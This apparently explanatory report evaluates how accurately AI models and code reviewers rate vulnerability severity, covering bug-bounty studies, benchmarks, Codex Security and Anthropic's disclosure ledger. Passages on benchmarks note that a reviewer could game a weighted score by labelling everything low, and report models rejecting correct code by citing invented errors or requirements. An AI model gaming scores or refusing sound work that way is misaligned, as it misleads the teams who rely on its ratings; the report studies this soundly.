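The descriptions in these tests are short and tidy because someone wrote them after analysing the flaw. People who triage new reports get much messier text. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, trained on NVD descriptions, on early material such as bug reports and mailing-list posts. The model's average error rose from 0.89 to 1.31 points.

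Feng and colleagues studied 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform where companies reward outside researchers for reporting flaws. These reports are also written to persuade. A typical one describes the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it, and ends with the researcher's account of the possible harm. The reference rating was the vector the vendor and the researcher agreed on during triage.

The eight models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, two sizes of LLaMA 3.1 and several models small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Feng and colleagues varied whether the prompt contained a worked example and whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning, which gave 30 set-ups. GPT-4o and the larger LLaMA tied for the best accuracy at 49.58%, about ten points above always answering "medium". A word-count model scored 42.92%. With only 240 reports, each figure is uncertain by about six points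 either way, so the lead over the word-count model could be partly luck.

The errors were large, and most set-ups overrated more than they underrated:

| Share of reports | Lowest of 30 set-ups | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score too high | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Score too low | 7.2% | 47.9% |
| Off by more than three points | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Wrong by two bands or more | 5.0% | 41.6% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because it counts scores that were too high by even a tenth of a point. One set-up scored 47.9% of the reports too low, so it scored at most 52.1% too high, and its two kinds of error were close to balanced.

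The results for low-severity flaws are harder to excuse. Even with a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low reports. The sample is small (one success in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%), but all eight models did this poorly. None of them called more than ten reports low, and seven of the eight used "high" too often. They differed more in how many reports they rated critical. Qwen2.5-7B rated only two critical and GPT-3.5-turbo rated 46, when the correct number was 43. Some models therefore overrated minor flaws and underrated the worst ones.

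### What pushes the ratings up

To find out why, Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for four reports: three chosen at random and the only one in the set with a severity of "none". They concluded that the models treated possible harm as demonstrated harm, treated serious harm as a sign that the attack had crossed a security boundary, and filled gaps in the report with worst-case assumptions.

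One of the four reports describes a path traversal that lets an attacker overwrite files. Its author adds that an attacker could plant login keys or a webshell, a script for controlling the server remotely. The agreed vector rates confidentiality "none" because the flaw itself reveals no data. Every usable model rating was "high". DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that overwriting files allows an attacker to run code, which exposes data. For a remote flaw with no obstacles that otherwise only lets an attacker change data, rating confidentiality "high" instead of "none" raises the score from 7.5 to 9.1, or from high to critical severity.

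The models weren't obviously wrong here. Someone who can plant login keys on a server can often log in to it, and FIRST asks scorers to assume the reasonable worst case. Feng and colleagues concede that CVSS doesn't define how far a scorer should follow such a chain of consequences.

The scope error is clearer, because FIRST has published the correct answer. In one of its examples, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is unchanged despite the serious harm, because Word and the files it can reach are under the same security authority. All eight models answered "changed". GPT-4o's explanation was that the damage crosses from the application into the operating system. A newer model answered correctly, though it may have memorized the example. People find scope hard too, but in the survey by Wunder and colleagues, only a bit more than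 a third chose "changed" for any given flaw. For a remote flaw that requires an ordinary account and does full damage, wrongly choosing "changed" raises the score from 8.8 to 9.9.

Missing information caused problems mainly with software libraries. A report may show that a library function is dangerous but omit whether outsiders can reach it over a network. The models often rated a flaw higher after writing that the report was incomplete, and GPT-4o explicitly described this as conservative. Feng and colleagues count this as an error, on the grounds that CVSS treats missing information as unknown.

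But NVD's policy is to assume the worst, as in the curl dispute, and under its *Vulnerability Metrics* a published vulnerability with no details gets a 10.0. A model that does the same could be right by NVD's standard and wrong by Huntr's. Still, the assumption isn't very reliable even against NVD's own scores. Sanvito and colleagues let models answer "don't know" and converted those answers to the most severe option. GPT-4o answered "don't know" only 1% of the time, and the most severe option matched NVD's in 55% of those cases.

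These three causes are plausible, but four reports and a textbook example can't show how much of the overrating each one explains. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't count the causes across all 240 reports. They also argue that the upward drift is specific to language models, because their word-count models put most reports in the medium band. Dixit and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, since their word-count classifier drifted upward as much as their language model did when it had to predict vectors.

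### Why low ratings are so rare

A reviewer can justify a high severity rating by describing one plausible way to do serious damage, but to justify a low rating, it has to rule out every way to do more damage than that rating implies.

The CVSS formula sets demanding conditions for a low rating. A remote flaw that only leaks a little information scores 5.3, which is medium, if nothing stands in the attacker's way. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, it scores 4.3, still medium. It only becomes low, at 3.5, if the attack also requires a victim to do something. To rate this flaw low, the scorer therefore has to be sure that the leak is minor, that the attacker can't change anything or disrupt the service, and that the attack needs both an account and a victim's action.

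A bug bounty report rarely establishes all this, because its author has little reason to list what an attacker can't do. A model that reads only the report has no good way to find the missing information, but one that can read the code might be able to check whether an attacker could do anything worse than the report describes.

Models may also miss low-severity flaws because these flaws are uncommon. They make up about 10% of the Huntr reports and under 2% of the CVEs that Dixit and colleagues used for training, so a scorer who isn't sure will be right more often by guessing medium. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model recognised 11.4% of low-severity flaws, and the word-count classifier recognised only 1.1% when it predicted bands directly. A model's failure to recognise these flaws therefore doesn't prove that a dramatic report misled it.

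### Disputed labels and newer models

The Huntr labels came out of a negotiation, and other scorers might not accept them. NVD had also scored the four reports that Feng and colleagues used for a later trial, and it disagreed with Huntr on three. One of these was about a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Huntr's label is 8.1 (high), and NVD's is 3.5 (low). Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could change the address, reset the password and take over the account, a claim that isn't in the report. It scored the flaw 6.1, which is two points below Huntr's label and 2.6 above NVD's.

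If the negotiated labels are too high, the models overrate severity by more than the results suggest. It is hard to tell whether the labels are too high, because researchers and vendors have opposite incentives and NVD scored one of the four reports higher than Huntr did.

The bigger limitation is that the main test included none of the models that lead the field now. Feng and colleagues reply that more capable models weren't more accurate in their test, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o. That is a weak argument, because none of the eight models they tested is close to current ones. Jafarikhah and colleagues did find progress between generations on short descriptions, where GPT-5 was five points ahead of GPT-4o on average and nine points ahead on confidentiality.

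The trial with newer models covered only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on those four reports. Opus had tools and Haiku didn't, so the trial can't separate the effect of a better model from that of the tools. It does show that a recent model can still invent an account takeover. Both models also showed some caution that the older models lacked. When the prompt allowed "undetermined" as an answer, they gave it for attack vector and privileges required on all three library reports. Feng and colleagues plan a full test of frontier models once they have the funding.

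In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight security benchmarks, some of which involve vulnerability scoring, using models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found that the test software can matter more than the model. One benchmark made models stop writing at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it gave any answer. Fixing this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 points. When they ran all the benchmarks with standardised settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

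Severity tests also differ in what they count as correct. AthenaBench, one of the audited benchmarks, grades a model by how far its CVSS score is from the published one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses the same prompts on 116,711 CVEs, grouped by publication date, but counts an answer as correct only if all eight metrics match. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model would score 48% under that rule, although it gets 70% of the severity bands right.

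## Testing reviewers that read code and code changes

An AI reviewer that reads code has to infer who can reach a flaw and what damage they could do. Its severity labels also follow the product's own definition, which often isn't CVSS.

### What the labels mean and what they trigger

Codex Security, OpenAI's reviewer, rates severity near the end of a scan. According to OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, the model builds a threat model, looks for candidate flaws and tries to validate each one. It then bases the severity on an attack-path analysis of how realistically an attacker could reach the flaw and how much harm would follow.

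Kortix's *Security Attack Path Analysis*, a copy of OpenAI's instructions for this step, reserves "critical" for findings that imply an immediate and likely threat. A high or critical finding also needs a credible attack that a professional could accept without a long speculative argument. These criteria combine damage with likelihood and strength of evidence, so a reviewer that follows them faithfully can rate a flaw higher or lower than CVSS does. The instructions list cross-site scripting with proven impact, such as theft of a login session, as an example of a critical finding, although a typical flaw of this type has a CVSS score of 6.1 (medium). Under these instructions, a denial of service that is easy to mitigate usually shouldn't stay high, although a remote crash that an attacker can cause without obstacles scores 7.5 (high).

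The criteria for critical and high findings also overlap. Both lists include flaws that let an attacker write files where they could lead to code execution. The critical entry also requires proof that an attacker can trigger the flaw, but the checklist for high findings requires a credible attack too, so two careful readers could put the same flaw in different bands.

According to OpenAI's documentation for its command-line tool, scans only produce a report by default, but teams can set a severity at which the build fails. They can also turn on a hook that scans code before each commit and blocks the commit if it finds a high-severity issue.

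Anthropic's Code Review, a separate product from Claude Security, comments on pull requests (proposed code changes) and mostly looks for ordinary bugs. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* lists three labels: "normal" for a bug that the programmer should fix before merging, "nit" for a minor issue, and "pre-existing", which describes when a bug arrived rather than how severe it is. Newer documentation renames "normal" to "Important". Because that label covers everything worth fixing before a merge, converting it to one of the four severity bands requires rating the finding again.

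Anthropic's *Code Review* says that the product never blocks a merge itself but does publish the number of findings under each label, which a team's build system can act on. Teams can also write their own definition of "Important" in a settings file, according to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, so results from one customer may not apply to another.

Google's Gemini Code Assist posts a review comment only if the severity it assigns meets a threshold, according to Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub*. The default threshold is medium, but the developers of Bazel, an open-source build tool, have set it to critical. With that setting, Gemini won't post a comment about a critical flaw that it underrates as high, so nobody will notice the mistake. Testers should set the threshold to low before collecting ratings, or the worst underratings will be missing from the results.

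### What code review benchmarks score

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on 150 code changes. They used software to plant bugs in 100 of them and took the other 50 from real bug fixes in projects such as React and Flask. Every bug in the answer key and every finding from a model has a file, a line range, a type and a severity band. A finding clearly matches a bug if it has the right file, a compatible type and a location within five lines. Claude Opus 4.6 decides the unclear cases. The matching rules ignore the severity band.

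Kumar and colleagues use severity only to weight findings. Besides plain F1, they report a weighted version in which a critical finding is worth 4 points, a high one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. Suppose a change contains one critical bug and four medium ones, worth 8 points in total. If one reviewer finds only the critical bug, another finds only the four medium ones, and neither raises false alarms, their plain F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.89. Their weighted scores are both 0.67, because each found half the points.

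This is a sensible way to reward a reviewer for finding serious bugs. But if the weights come from the answer key, the reviewer's own severity labels don't affect the score, and the first reviewer would still get 0.67 after labelling the critical bug "low".

The published definition doesn't specify whose severity label sets the weight, and a false alarm has only the label the reviewer gave it. If that label is used, a false alarm marked low counts against the reviewer an eighth as much as one marked critical, so a reviewer could raise its score by marking everything low.

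The weighting reversed the order of two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on plain F1 (0.365 to 0.343) but lower on weighted F1 (0.485 to 0.543). Sonnet may have found relatively more of the serious bugs, or its false alarms may have carried less weight. Either could be true even if its severity labels were inaccurate.

The findings and the answer key both have severity bands, so building a confusion matrix from the matched pairs would take little work. The answer key would need checking first, because for the real changes Kumar and colleagues used the lines that a fix altered as the bug's location, and those lines don't show how severe the bug was. The matrix would also consist almost entirely of planted bugs, since Haiku, the best model, had an F1 of 0.847 on those and 0.066 on the real changes, which were longer (a median of 117 lines, compared with five).

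### Scoring a flaw from a snippet

*On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested severity ratings directly by showing models a piece of C or C++ code and asking for a CVSS score. The team worked with Cisco but used its vulnerability records only to check that public data had a similar spread of scores. The code came from Big-Vul, a public collection of functions linked to CVEs. Each snippet was 50 to 300 characters long, and the prompts contained up to three scored examples.

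GPT-4o-mini did best, with a mean squared error of 3.08, or a typical error of about 1.75 points. This was barely better than always answering with the average correct score, which would have given a mean squared error of about 3.2, since the correct scores in that sample had a standard deviation of 1.79.

The open models, which a company can run on its own machines, did worse than a baseline that always gives the same score. CodeLlama-7B, which the study recommends for local use, had a lowest error of 5.86 in the main comparison, and the larger CodeLlama-13B had a lowest error of 4.90. The errors for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, were between 32 and 38. Answering zero every time would give an error of about 40, so probably either gpt-oss gave very low scores or the script extracted the wrong numbers from its answers.

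The models also didn't show the severity inflation that Feng and colleagues found with bug bounty reports. In a separate test on 600 snippets, GPT-4o-mini almost never answered "critical" and rated critical flaws as medium or as no vulnerability. This may be because a bare snippet doesn't describe the damage a flaw could cause.

Even a perfect judge couldn't have scored these snippets reliably, because CVSS depends heavily on who can reach the code. Take this 63-character function:

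`void set_name(char *dst, const char *src) { strcpy(dst, src); }`

Suppose a function copies text without checking that it fits, so a long input can overwrite memory and give an attacker full control. If anyone can send the text over the network, the flaw scores 9.8. If a victim has to open a file containing the text, the score is 7.8, and if only an administrator on the same machine can supply it, the score is 6.7. The same line of code can therefore be critical, high or medium severity, and to tell which, a reviewer needs to see the functions that call it, the login checks and how the software runs.

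Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that the snippets lack this context and that Big-Vul's labels can be wrong. They also treat their results as an upper bound, since the models may have seen the public scores in training. Some of the snippets may also contain no flaw to rate, because Big-Vul includes harmless functions from the files that a fix changed and gives them the same CVE and score. The study's selection rules cover length, description and score but don't mention removing these functions.

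None of this shows how well a model would rate the same flaws with access to the whole codebase. A tester should give the reviewer at least the code on the path from the attacker's input to the flaw, and record which deployment facts the reviewer had.

### OpenAI's 90% figure

OpenAI's Codex Security reads whole codebases. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cut the product's rate of findings with over-reported severity by more than 90% during the private beta, but it didn't give the rate before or after. A fall from 40% of findings to 4% would greatly change a team's repair queue, but most teams would hardly notice a fall from 5% to 0.5%.

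OpenAI also didn't say whether its own security staff, outside experts, customers or someone else decided that a rating was too high. Codex Security lets customers change a finding's severity and uses their changes to refine its threat model. If OpenAI used those changes to identify inflated ratings, any that customers left unchanged would have looked correct. The changes would also have influenced the later ratings they were used to judge.

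The figure covers only one direction of error, and a reviewer can remove over-reporting by rating everything lower. The imaginary reviewer B from earlier rated 30 of 100 flaws one band too high and the other 70 correctly. Moving all its labels down one band, with "low" left unchanged, would cut over-reporting by 100%, but exact agreement would fall from 70% to 42% and all ten critical flaws would be labelled high.

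To interpret the claim, a reader would need two confusion matrices, from before and after the improvement, for the same findings or for random samples from the same codebases. The raters shouldn't know which version produced a label. The matrices would have to exclude false alarms, because OpenAI also reports that it more than halved the false positive rate, and removing false alarms could reduce over-reporting even if the tool judged the severity of real flaws no better.

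The samples would also have to be fairly large. Suppose over-reporting fell from 40 of 200 findings in one sample to 4 of 200 in another. The measured reduction would be 90%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%.

According to the announcement, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high findings. These counts show that the product rarely rates findings critical, but not that those 792 ratings were correct. OpenAI's later scan guide and the copied instructions explain how the model should rate severity but don't provide the missing baseline, reference or sample.

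### How prompt detail changes a verdict

Instructions unrelated to severity, such as a request to explain or fix a bug, can also change a reviewer's judgment. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this on a simpler judgment than severity by asking five models whether a short Python function met a written requirement. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct version and a buggy one.

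One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. On HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks, the models rejected this share of the correct functions:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
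| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest, though the rate didn't always rise steadily in between. The models also accepted buggy code less often. GPT-4o's false acceptances on these tasks fell from 2.4% to zero, so the extra detail mostly made the model stricter rather than more accurate. Nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections cited a logic error that wasn't there, and another 14% cited an invented requirement.

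A replication suggests the effect is real but much smaller in current models. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave the same tasks, plus Java versions of some, to six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. After removing programs whose labels failed an audit, Farrag found that the models rejected 10.6% of correct programs with the shortest prompt and 16.0% with the longest. Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately, became only 1.9 points stricter, compared with 7.8 for Haiku.

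Many of the remaining rejections that had been counted as wrong were correct. For one set of tasks, the original test code defined its checks but never ran them. Farrag found defects in 79 supposedly correct programs that had passed his own audit. With corrected labels, the false rejection rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. These may be slightly too low, because he looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

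Neither study asked for a severity band, so it remains open whether asking for an explanation or a fix also raises severity ratings. But the prompt is clearly part of what a tester is testing, and a result from one prompt may not hold for another. Farrag's corrections also give testers a reason to read the reviewer's explanation before counting a high rating as inflated. In 29 of 39 programs that a late check proved defective, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect.

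### Running a repeatability test

Human scorers changed the severity band for 43% of the flaws they rated twice. None of the studies discussed so far gives the equivalent figure for an AI reviewer's severity labels. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues ran some settings 30 times but reported the average error, not how often the runs agreed.

In Farrag's data on yes-or-no verdicts, the models happened to answer 3,341 requests twice, and the verdict changed in 88 cases (2.6%). But when a model rejected a correct program and judged it again, it accepted the program in 28 of 167 cases (17%). An average over mostly easy cases can hide a lot of instability in the doubtful ones, and severity ratings near the edge of a band are probably doubtful more often than verdicts on short functions.

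A team can measure this for its own reviewer. It should collect about 100 findings from several codebases, with enough in each band, and remove the labels. The reviewer then rates each finding several times under each of four conditions:

1. **Same input.** Keep the code, threat model, prompt, model and settings fixed. Start a new session for every run, so that the reviewer can't see its earlier ratings.
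2. **Neutral rewording.** Rename variables or paraphrase the description of the change without altering any facts. Run the project's tests to confirm that the code still behaves the same, and have a second person check that the new wording doesn't hint at more or less damage.
3. **Changed prompt.** Ask for a label alone, then for a label with an explanation and a fix. Leave the severity criteria as they are.
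4. **New model version.** Return to the original wording and prompt, and change only the model.

The fourth condition can be hard to arrange with a commercial product, because the maker may change the instructions too. skills.sh's *Security Attack Path Analysis*, a later copy of OpenAI's instructions, is much shorter than the one described above. A team's ratings could therefore shift even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's tool can rerun an old scan and match and compare the findings from the two runs, and its API can require the original version of the instructions package. Editing severity labels between runs could still affect the comparison, because Codex Security may learn from the edits.

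A tester can judge whether a change in wording, prompt or model matters by comparing its effect with the reviewer's ordinary variation between runs. For example, two runs on the same input might agree 85% of the time, whether both use the original wording or both use the new one. If a run on the original wording and a run on the new one agree 84% of the time, the rewording made almost no difference, but if they agree only 70% of the time, the severity label depends on the wording. The tester should also report the average shift in severity bands, to distinguish a general rise in severity from scatter.

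The number of runs depends on what the team wants to know. If a finding usually gets one band but sometimes gets another, the chance that a test reveals this is:

| Runs per finding | Other band 20% of the time | Other band 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 96% |

Five runs are a reasonable default for estimating average repeatability. With 100 findings and four conditions, five runs produce 2,000 ratings. If the estimate is still too uncertain, adding findings usually helps more than adding runs, because repeated runs don't show how other findings would behave. When a label can block a release, findings near the threshold merit at least ten runs each, or 30 if a one-in-ten change would matter.

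The report should give the repeatability for each band and condition, how often each band replaced another, and the exact versions and settings used. It should also state how often the decision changed, which can be very different from how often the label changed. The earlier example of a finding rated high three times and critical twice has a repeatability of 40%, but a build system that blocks on any finding rated high or above would block all five times.

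Even rare shifts in severity ratings add up when one code change has many findings. If each of ten medium findings has an independent 3% chance of being rated high, about one run in four will produce at least one high finding and block the change.

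## Comparing ratings of new bugs with experts and maintainers

The earlier tests mostly used flaws that someone had already scored, or bugs that researchers had planted. Newly discovered bugs have an advantage because no model can have memorized their scores. Anthropic's disclosure ledger, its public record of flaws that Claude found in open-source software, includes Claude's ratings for thousands of them. Many also have a rating from outside experts or the project's maintainers.

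### Up to three ratings per bug

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the three ratings. Claude gives the first when it analyses the bug, before any outside review. One of the six outside firms that triage the findings for Anthropic gives the second. The firm reproduces the bug and then writes a report for the maintainer. The maintainer's rating comes last, typically in a published security advisory, and many bugs don't have one.

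By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 findings that a firm had reviewed and 3,225 that no firm had reviewed. It sent some of the unreviewed findings because the maintainers asked for them.

Each ledger entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the report and any ratings that exist by then. Anthropic shows the ratings once it has reported the bug, and usually publishes the full report when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then check the report against the hash to detect later changes. A match doesn't prove that Claude's rating came before the firm's, because Anthropic may compute the hash long after the discovery. For a bug in Temporal, described below, it did so nearly seven weeks later.

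### The matrix of 2 November 2026

The dashboard compares Claude's first rating with the firm's for 1,868 findings. As in the earlier matrices, overratings are to the right of the diagonal:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
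| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Claude and the firms chose the same severity band for 1,643 findings (88.0%) and were one band apart on another 186, so 97.9% were within one band. A reviewer that always answered "high" would have been within one band almost as often, 97.1% of the time, but would have matched the firms exactly on only 65.4% of findings. Claude's higher rate of exact agreement therefore reflects an ability to tell these bugs apart by severity.

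The totals in the margins imply that chance alone would produce 45.8% agreement, which gives

κ = (0.880 − 0.458) ÷ (1 − 0.458) = 0.78

Kappa is 0.77 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. The quadratic figure is lower because the ratings for 39 findings were off by two or more bands, including 17 that were off by three.

Claude rated 169 findings too high and 56 too low. Although the mean signed error is only +0.08 bands, Claude used the critical label far too often. It called 302 findings critical, and the firms upheld 170 of those ratings (56%). A team that treated all of Claude's criticals as urgent would catch 170 of the 189 findings the firms rated critical, but its queue would be 60% longer than the firms' list.

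The boundary between medium and high looks much better. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms rated 1,411 that way. A build system that blocked high and critical findings using Claude's ratings would have blocked 57 that the firms rated lower, and let through 38 that they rated high or critical. A team that left Claude's medium and low findings unread would miss those 38, which make up 8.7% of the unread findings and include five that the firms rated critical.

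The firms lowered 14 of Claude's critical ratings to low but only eight to medium. Ordinary disagreement about degree would move more ratings to medium than to low. Perhaps the firms found an obstacle to exploiting these bugs that removed nearly all the danger, but the dashboard doesn't include their reasons.

### Whether the firms rated independently

People tend to stay close to a rating they have already seen, so 88% agreement means less if the firms knew Claude's answer. Anthropic does not mention hiding Claude's rating from them in its description of the process. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme to secure important software with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, says that the firms reproduce each issue and "re-assess its severity". That wording hints that they start from Claude's rating.

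Some report titles also contain a rating, such as "Critical vulnerability (cvss 9.8)" in the Rocket.Chat report. If Claude wrote that title, the firm almost certainly saw the rating, but the firm may have written the title itself after forming its own view.

The agreement is a little suspicious because it is far above the 41% for pairs of human scorers in the survey by Wunder and colleagues. Some of that gap is expected, since those scorers rated unusually contentious flaws from short descriptions, whereas the firms had the code and often a working reproduction. But a kappa of 0.78 is still high for two raters working separately. Anthropic could determine whether seeing the ratings influenced the firms by sending a second firm a random sample of reports with the ratings removed.

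### The April and May figures

Anthropic first published an agreement figure when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating on 89% of 198 reviewed reports, and to within one level on 98%. They wrote that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

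With 198 reports, sampling error alone is about four points either way. The bigger problem is that the reports weren't a random sample. Carlini and colleagues explain in the same post that Anthropic sorts its findings first and sends the most severe ones to human reviewers.

The results six weeks later were worse. By 22 May, the firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 1,587 were real and that reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as high or critical, which is 62% of all those reviewed and 69% of the real ones. Reviewers can have agreed with Claude's exact rating on at most 69% of the real findings, because they rated the rest below high.

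The 62% counts false alarms as failures, so it is the relevant figure for someone who receives an unchecked finding labelled high or critical. The 69% is the fair comparison for the November matrix, which contains no false alarms. In that matrix, the firms kept 1,373 of Claude's 1,430 high and critical findings (96%) in those two bands.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, concluded that Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models. That may be true, but these figures can't establish it, because no earlier model rated the same bugs. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the companies Epoch AI cites, praised a related skill. They said the model could chain minor bugs into serious attacks, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

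### Where the downgraded bugs went

In May, 493 real findings had failed to keep their high or critical rating. The November matrix covers a longer period but contains only 57 such findings, so more than 400 of the earlier ones are missing. Claude's ratings may have improved as Anthropic released newer models between May and November, but better ratings of new bugs wouldn't remove the old findings from the count.

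The most likely reason is selection. The matrix includes only firm-reviewed findings that are on the ledger, 1,868 in total, whereas the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November. Anthropic had reported 1,862 firm-reviewed findings to maintainers, almost the same number as in the matrix, so the matrix probably consists mostly of reported bugs. Because Anthropic reports critical and high findings first, a bug that a firm has downgraded may still be in the backlog and so not lower the agreement figure.

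This is an inference, since Anthropic hasn't published a matrix for all 6,009. For selection to turn 69% into 96%, upheld findings would also have to be about eleven times as likely as downgraded ones to reach the matrix.

Giving priority to serious bugs can't be the whole explanation either. The matrix contains 367 bugs that both Claude and the firm rated medium, but only 31 that the firm lowered to medium. If Anthropic held bugs back simply because a firm called them medium, both groups would wait equally long. Some downgraded findings may have been duplicates or fallen outside what the project counts as a security problem. Anthropic says it found many duplicates before the November update and stopped counting them. The firms may also have revised some ratings.

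Adding 436 downgraded findings (493 minus 57) to the matrix would reduce exact agreement from 88% to 71%. That overcorrects, because the findings outside the matrix must also include many on which Claude and the firm agreed. Agreement across everything the firms reviewed is probably below 88%, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate how far below.

### Maintainers as the reference

Maintainers disagree with Claude more than the firms do. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) looked at ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these bugs high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

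Even without the full matrix, these two percentages limit how often Claude and the maintainers could have agreed. Claude must have rated at least 40% of the bugs high or critical when the maintainers rated them lower, so their ratings matched exactly on at most 60%. Maintainers upheld at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5).

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate, because the ledger then had 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. This argument is weak because a real bug can take months to fix, and Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new hash.

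The software supply chain company Echo compared ratings for 27 CVEs from the programme. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the totals for each band and reports 14 mismatches, 13 of them too high. It also says that one of Claude's eight critical ratings held, and describes the Temporal and MinIO downgrades. Together, these facts allow only one possible matrix:

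| Claude's rating | Reference: critical | Reference: high | Reference: medium | Reference: low | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| High | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 27 |

Exact agreement is 13 of 27 (48%), and the mean signed error is +0.56 bands, about seven times the figure from Anthropic's matrix. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for exact agreement is about 31% to 66%, but even the top of that range is far below 88%. Of the 14 errors, 13 are positive, a split so lopsided that it would occur less than once in 500 tests if errors in both directions were equally likely.

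Most of the errors were small. Every overrated bug except those in Temporal and MinIO was one band too high, and the only underrated bug, in the command-line tool jq, was one band too low.

The four comparisons can be put on the same scale by asking how often the reference kept a real finding in the top two bands:

| Comparison | Reference | Real findings Claude rated high or critical | Still high or critical |
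| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, November | Security firms | 1,430 | 96% |
| Anthropic, May | Mostly security firms | 1,587 | 69% |
| Echo | Maintainers and independent CVSS scoring | 23 | 70% |
| VulnCheck | Maintainers | Not stated | At most 56% |

The November matrix is the outlier. The other three differ from one another in their references and samples, and none of the samples is random. Echo could use only bugs that already had public CVEs, and VulnCheck only bugs that a maintainer had rated. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Maintainers may publish advisories sooner for serious bugs, which would make Claude look better, or for simple bugs that are quick to fix.

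A maintainer's lower rating also doesn't prove that Claude was wrong, since vendors have their own reasons to prefer low scores. The two largest downgrades in Echo's set show how much a severity rating can depend on the details.

### Temporal and MinIO

Temporal is an open-source system that runs long, multi-step jobs called workflows. It keeps different users' workflows in separate namespaces. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), one component checked the namespace in one field of a request, then acted on a second field without checking it. It also sent its commands over an internal connection that treats every caller as an administrator. An attacker in one namespace could therefore make the component change or delete workflows in another.

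Claude rated the flaw critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, which is low. As Help Net Security explains, the attacker needs to control a namespace that already holds a privileged internal credential, and can reach only workflows they already know about. Claude correctly described what the code would do with a malicious request but overestimated how many people could send one.

Claude had found the flaw by reading the code, and Anthropic noted in its report that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the software. A reproduction might have exposed the missing credential. The record also shows no rating from a security firm, so this three-band error isn't in the matrix. (Temporal had released a patch on 15 April, more than three weeks before Anthropic sent its report.)

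MinIO is a storage system that spreads files across several servers. A flaw let a request from one server to another name a path outside the storage folder and read whatever was there. The sender needed the cluster's root token, in effect its master key. Claude rated the flaw critical, the security firm rated it high, and the maintainers settled on medium. A copy of the record on the vulnerability site Vulners names the firm as Doyensec.

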